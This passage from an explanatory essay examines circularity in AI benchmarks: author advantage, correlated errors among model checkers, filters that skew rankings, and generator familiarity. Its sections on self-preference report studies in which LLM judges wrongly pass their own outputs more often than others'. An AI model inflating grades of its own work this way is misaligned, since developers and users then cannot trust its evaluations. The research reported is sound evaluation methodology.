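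Yuan and colleagues found a larger self-bias in math, mostly because of wrong answer keys. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that their checks flagged as having wrong answers, which probably removed much of the bias too. The candidates also answered close to 90% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a bias to appear.

Researchers can instead exclude each model's own questions. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 models write 30 math problems each and solve the problems that the others wrote. This creates a different imbalance, because the author of the hardest problems doesn't have to solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was that author, and the other models solved only 62.9% of its problems on average. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that takes the difficulty of each problem into account:

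P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here s is the solver's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. Each entry skipped only the problems it had written itself. Some models entered twice, with high and low reasoning effort, so a model could still face problems it had written at the other setting.

Another option is to pool tests written by many models. In math experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who had already corrected individual questions, pooling reduced self-bias to 0.031 with three authors and 0.008 with seven. If four models contribute equally and each has an 8-point advantage on its own tests, each gains 2 points on the pooled test. The four can then be compared fairly, but a new model that wrote none of the tests starts 2 points behind.

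### Can a model write a test that it fails?

A model can write a test that is too hard for it, because setting a problem can take much less work than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding the two primes from their product can take far longer. Checking a proposed answer only takes another multiplication. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but playing well takes years of practice. A test's author also knows things that the candidate has to find out, such as which drawer contains the key.

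o1's losses on gg-bench are a practical example. In Cross Over, one of the games that o1 wrote, players move pieces along a track and try to enter the opponent's territory or capture all the opponent's pieces. o1 exchanged pieces and left its own territory undefended, while one of its pieces never moved. Writing the rules of Cross Over didn't require o1 to look several moves ahead, but playing it did.

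Much of the difficulty also came from the trained opponent, which o1 didn't write. Verma and colleagues point out that they can make the benchmark harder or easier by choosing a stronger or weaker version of that opponent. In a single-player game, the difficulty would have to come from the rules and levels.

The objection is stronger when the model that writes the test also has to supply the answers. A model that can't solve its own math problem may give the wrong answer and then mark correct solutions as wrong. In MathDuels, a separate model checks every problem that at least one solver appears to get wrong, and it can replace the original answer with a solver's. AutoGym reduces the risk by computing the answer from the finished environment.

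Writing good tests still takes skill, as GPT-4o's ten surviving games show, but it's a different skill from passing them. BenchBench found a correlation of only about 0.37, from just a few models, between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author.

Models can also make their problems harder when asked. Xu and colleagues had four strong models write math problems in a single step, and the solvers got 5.1% of them wrong. When the models first planned their approach and then revised each problem to make it harder, the error rate rose to 25.0%. Even so, 39% of the problems in the main MathDuels test were solved by every solver.

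A problem that looks advanced isn't always hard to solve. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that required advanced mathematics, and about nine in ten solvers got it right. Fewer than six in ten solved a two-sentence puzzle it wrote about coloring the corners of a 12-sided shape.

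## When models check tests that models wrote

Giving a test to models that didn't write it avoids the author advantage, but the model that checked the test may share the author's mistakes. In the key-and-door game, the candidate has to enter the hall within six actions. Suppose the author model's code accepts an entry only before the sixth action, and the validator model also takes "within six" to mean "before the sixth". The validator finds no conflict between the code and the instructions and approves the game. A candidate that enters the hall on its sixth action has followed the instructions, but the grader fails it. The reference solution takes only four actions, so playing it wouldn't expose the mistake.

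### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

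Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The last column below assumes that 30 of 100 environments are faulty and that the checkers never reject a good one:

| Miss rate of each checker | Correlation | Faults that both miss | Faulty share of approved environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 1.7% |
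| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 1.8% |

At a correlation of 0.36, halving each checker's miss rate does about as much good as making the checkers fully independent.

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. They read the models' verdicts partly with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore give more weight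 to its accuracy than to whether it comes from a different family.

Two checkers can sometimes reveal a shared mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the same false one. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the answers two models agreed on were false, but this method could prove only 2 to 11% false. It can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently. Two checkers that misread "within six" in the same way would accept the wrong reading and reject the right one without contradicting themselves.

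### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Models' errors may therefore become more correlated as models improve.

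In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can attract any reader, but shared errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

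Larger panels add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula for grouped levels also works for judges:

effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous panel can approve a faulty environment.

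These studies used questions, while an environment is mostly code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program many times in three programming languages. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

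The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points. The most common shared mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Different agents made this mistake in different languages. An ambiguous rule about angles caused some of the other failures.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. A group of three fails only when at least two of its programs fail on the same input, so all the remaining failures were shared. The experiment repeated a 1986 study in which 27 human programmers worked separately and also made many of the same mistakes.

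### Why the checker shouldn't see the code first

A checker can also adopt a mistake from the work it is checking. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected programs with subtle faults and had five models, most of them small, write tests for them. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when the model saw only the task description.

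Showing models both the description and the code gave almost the same result as showing them the code alone. Asking them to reason first or check their own tests didn't close the gap. The models seem to have treated the code as a guide to what the program should do.

In AutoEnv, the same coding agents write the game, its level generator and the validator that checks the levels, so a misreading in the game can easily end up in the validator too. It would be safer to have another model work out the expected results from the specification before it sees any code. That model could still miss many faults, given the 25% detection rate. However, the researchers had selected faults that were hard to find, so the rate for ordinary mistakes should be higher.

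### AutoEnv's two-model test

AutoEnv also checks environments by having two models play them, which doesn't depend on anyone reading the code correctly. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and discarded an environment if GPT-4o-mini, which they considered the weaker model, consistently earned higher rewards. Of the environments that reached this stage, 74.7% passed. The rate was 87.0% for environments whose themes a person had reviewed and 70.3% for the rest.

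The purpose was to remove environments with nearly random rewards, since a game of luck can't measure ability. But random rewards shouldn't favor the same model consistently. If "consistently" means winning three comparisons out of three, GPT-4o-mini would do this in only one in eight games of pure chance, and the other seven would pass.

A consistent win for the weaker model is better evidence of a systematic cause. The code may reward the wrong outcome, or there may be a shortcut that only the weaker model takes. Either would be a good reason to reject the environment, but DeepSeek may also just be worse at that kind of game.

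The main objection is that the test keeps environments that confirm a ranking the researchers already assumed. Suppose 100 environments all work properly, and DeepSeek scores 40% and GPT-4o-mini 20% on 75 of them, with the scores reversed on the other 25. DeepSeek's true average is then 35% and GPT-4o-mini's is 25%. Removing the 25 environments where GPT-4o-mini wins changes the averages to 40% and 20%, which doubles the gap from 10 points to 20.

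DeepSeek is probably the better player, but the 22-point gap between the two models' published scores is unreliable because the filter may have widened it. The filter could also help other models with strengths like DeepSeek's. Zhang and colleagues list "imperfect reliability verification" among AutoEnv's limitations.

Verma and colleagues avoided this problem in gg-bench by comparing saved versions of a trained player, none of which was a candidate. Another option that doesn't require assuming which candidate is stronger is to compare a competent agent with one that moves at random, over many runs. If the competent agent does clearly better, skill matters. If it doesn't, the rewards may be random, or the game may be too hard for that agent.

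### Keeping only the tasks that models can solve

Another common filter keeps a task only if some current model has solved it. A success shows the task isn't broken, unless the grader gave a false pass. But the filter also removes working tasks that are too hard for today's models. Suppose current models can solve 70 of 100 tasks, another 20 are too hard for them, and 10 are broken. The filter removes all 30 unsolved tasks. The best models will then score close to 100%, and a future model that could solve the 20 hard tasks will get no credit for it.

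The filter also favors the models that do the selecting. Suppose A, B and C can each solve 60% of the original tasks, and their successes are independent:

| Tasks kept | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those A solved | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Those A or B solved | 71% | 71% | 60% |

Real models' successes overlap, so the actual differences would be smaller. But the overlap also means that models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the filter removes the tasks that would expose their shared weaknesses. Replaying a known solution is a better filter because it doesn't require any model to find the solution unaided.

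### Do judges favor their own output?

Many tests use a model to grade written answers or whole runs, and the judge may be one of the candidates. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that decide whether an output meets each item on a list of criteria. They first used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test, so they knew the right verdicts. For each judge, they calculated:

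self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the software tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, so it probably gave other models very few false passes, which makes the ratio large. On the instruction-following test, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but most of these differences could have been due to chance.

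The effect on a score can be much smaller than the ratio suggests. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the criteria a candidate fails instead of 10%, the ratio is 1.5, but a candidate that fails 40% of all criteria gains only two points. On HealthBench, a medical chat test with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on the instruction-following test but didn't remove it.

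Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned earlier measurements of this bias. A judge that answers a question badly may also be unsure how to grade it, so it may prefer a bad answer whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge prefers its own bad answer) − P(judge prefers another model's bad answer)

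In both cases, the judge compares the bad answer with the same better one. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B still showed a large bias on one test of helpfulness, where its measured self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models that chose between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues also found the bias strongest in that kind of comparison. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias in pass-or-fail grading remained after they accounted for each task's difficulty and the judge's quality.

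Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, found no systematic self-preference among three judges of customer-service agents. Each judge scored pairs of conversations, and its accuracy was the share of pairs in which it gave the better conversation a higher score. The table compares each judge's accuracy on conversations generated by the same model with its accuracy on the others. The third column gives the same difference for the average of all 25 judges in the study, calculated from their published accuracies:

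| Judge | Its accuracy on its own conversations, compared with the others | Average judge's accuracy on the same conversations, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.1 points | +7.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Nemotron Lightning 3.5 | −15.7 points | −7.6 points |

Most of gpt-oss-120b's apparent advantage comes from its conversations being easier for every judge. But this comparison is a weak test of self-preference, because both conversations in a pair came from the same model. A judge that gave all its own conversations an extra 0.2 points would rank them just as accurately, but it would raise its own score on a leaderboard.

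A model that judges its own answers can also score them too high without favoring its own work, because it passes wrong answers when it can't detect the errors. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated less accurate models that shared its mistakes and underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. Hiding who wrote an answer won't fix this, but a more accurate judge or a check in code can.

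### When training and test environments come from similar generators

A candidate can also score higher because it trained in environments like those in the test. Li and colleagues describe a cycle in which agents learn from environments and developers then adapt the environments to the improved agents. If similar pipelines also produce the tests, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the generator.

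New levels prevent an agent from memorizing old answers, but the agent can still learn the game's rules or patterns the generator repeats. For example, an agent trained on thousands of generated websites might learn that only the venue named in the task has a working page. This would help it on WebForge's wedding site but not on a real booking site.

Zhang and colleagues designed AutoEnv's learning experiments to measure how well agents learned particular games. Each environment's own level generator supplied the training levels, and the test levels stayed fixed. On six environments, the best of eight learning methods raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 35.0% to 43.0%. On all 36, the best of four methods raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 39.4% to 42.4%. These gains don't show whether the agents would also do better in another author's games.

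Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the environments and took the test, and in the learning experiments it also rewrote other agents' prompts and code. If it made the same assumptions about rules when writing the environments and when improving the agents, it could have passed on to those agents its advantage from having written the environments.

One way to estimate the effect of familiarity is to compare an agent's improvement on generated tests with its improvement elsewhere. By this measure, nearly half the gain in the GUI-Genesis experiment was specific to the generated apps. Much more of Weblica's gain carried over to live sites, though the tasks there were different.

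Keeping the test levels secret isn't enough to make a test independent if the generator is public. AutoEnv's code is public, so anyone can use it to generate training environments. Developers who want an independent test should keep all environments from at least one generator out of training and report which generators supplied the training data.

### Checks from outside the loop

Each of the following methods can break some kinds of circularity but not others:

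| Method | Circularity it breaks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Reliance on a model's opinion that the code works | The expected result contains the same misreading as the code |
| A search program or other formal solver | Selection by what current models can solve | The solver works from incorrect rules |
| Human play | A misreading shared by the author and validator models | People misread the rule too, or never reach the fault |
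| Author models from other families | Author advantage, and some familiarity with one generator | Different families make the same mistakes |
| Hand-made games | Dependence of the test's content on models | People make mistakes, or developers train on imitations |

Running the code is the easiest check to repeat, but it needs an independent expected result. For the key-and-door game, someone should first work out from the instructions that entering the hall on the sixth action wins, then run that case.

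A formal solver can find a solution that no current model would find, so developers can keep very hard tasks. A search can also prove that a small game has no solution. But the solver takes the rules in the code as given. If the code rejects an entry on the sixth action, the solver will treat that as a rule of the game.

The most direct way to check for a misreading that models share is to have people play the environments. Kohli also calculated the effective number of independent votes for human annotators and got between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority view of human annotators was taken as the right answer. People's time is best used playing a random sample of the environments that the models approved, since the shared mistakes remain there.

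Using author models from several families is most useful for reducing author advantage, especially in a crossed design. It does less to prevent shared misreadings, as the radar program experiment showed.

People write the rules of hand-made games without using models. A current example is ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of games for testing agents. The documentation page *Games* describes them as "hand crafted environments" that test abstraction and reasoning. The candidate plays in turns on a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each with one of 16 values. It chooses from a fixed set of actions, and the program reports whether the game is still running, won or over. Each game's identifier includes a version number, so researchers can say exactly which version they used.

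Researchers could test an agent on ARC-AGI-3, whose grid games are made by hand, before and after it trains in generated environments. If its score rises sharply on new generated environments but not on ARC-AGI-3, it may have learned patterns specific to the generator. It may also have learned skills that grid games don't need, such as filling in forms, so hand-made websites would be a better comparison for a web agent. ARC-AGI-3 will become a less independent test if developers train agents on thousands of model-written imitations of its games.
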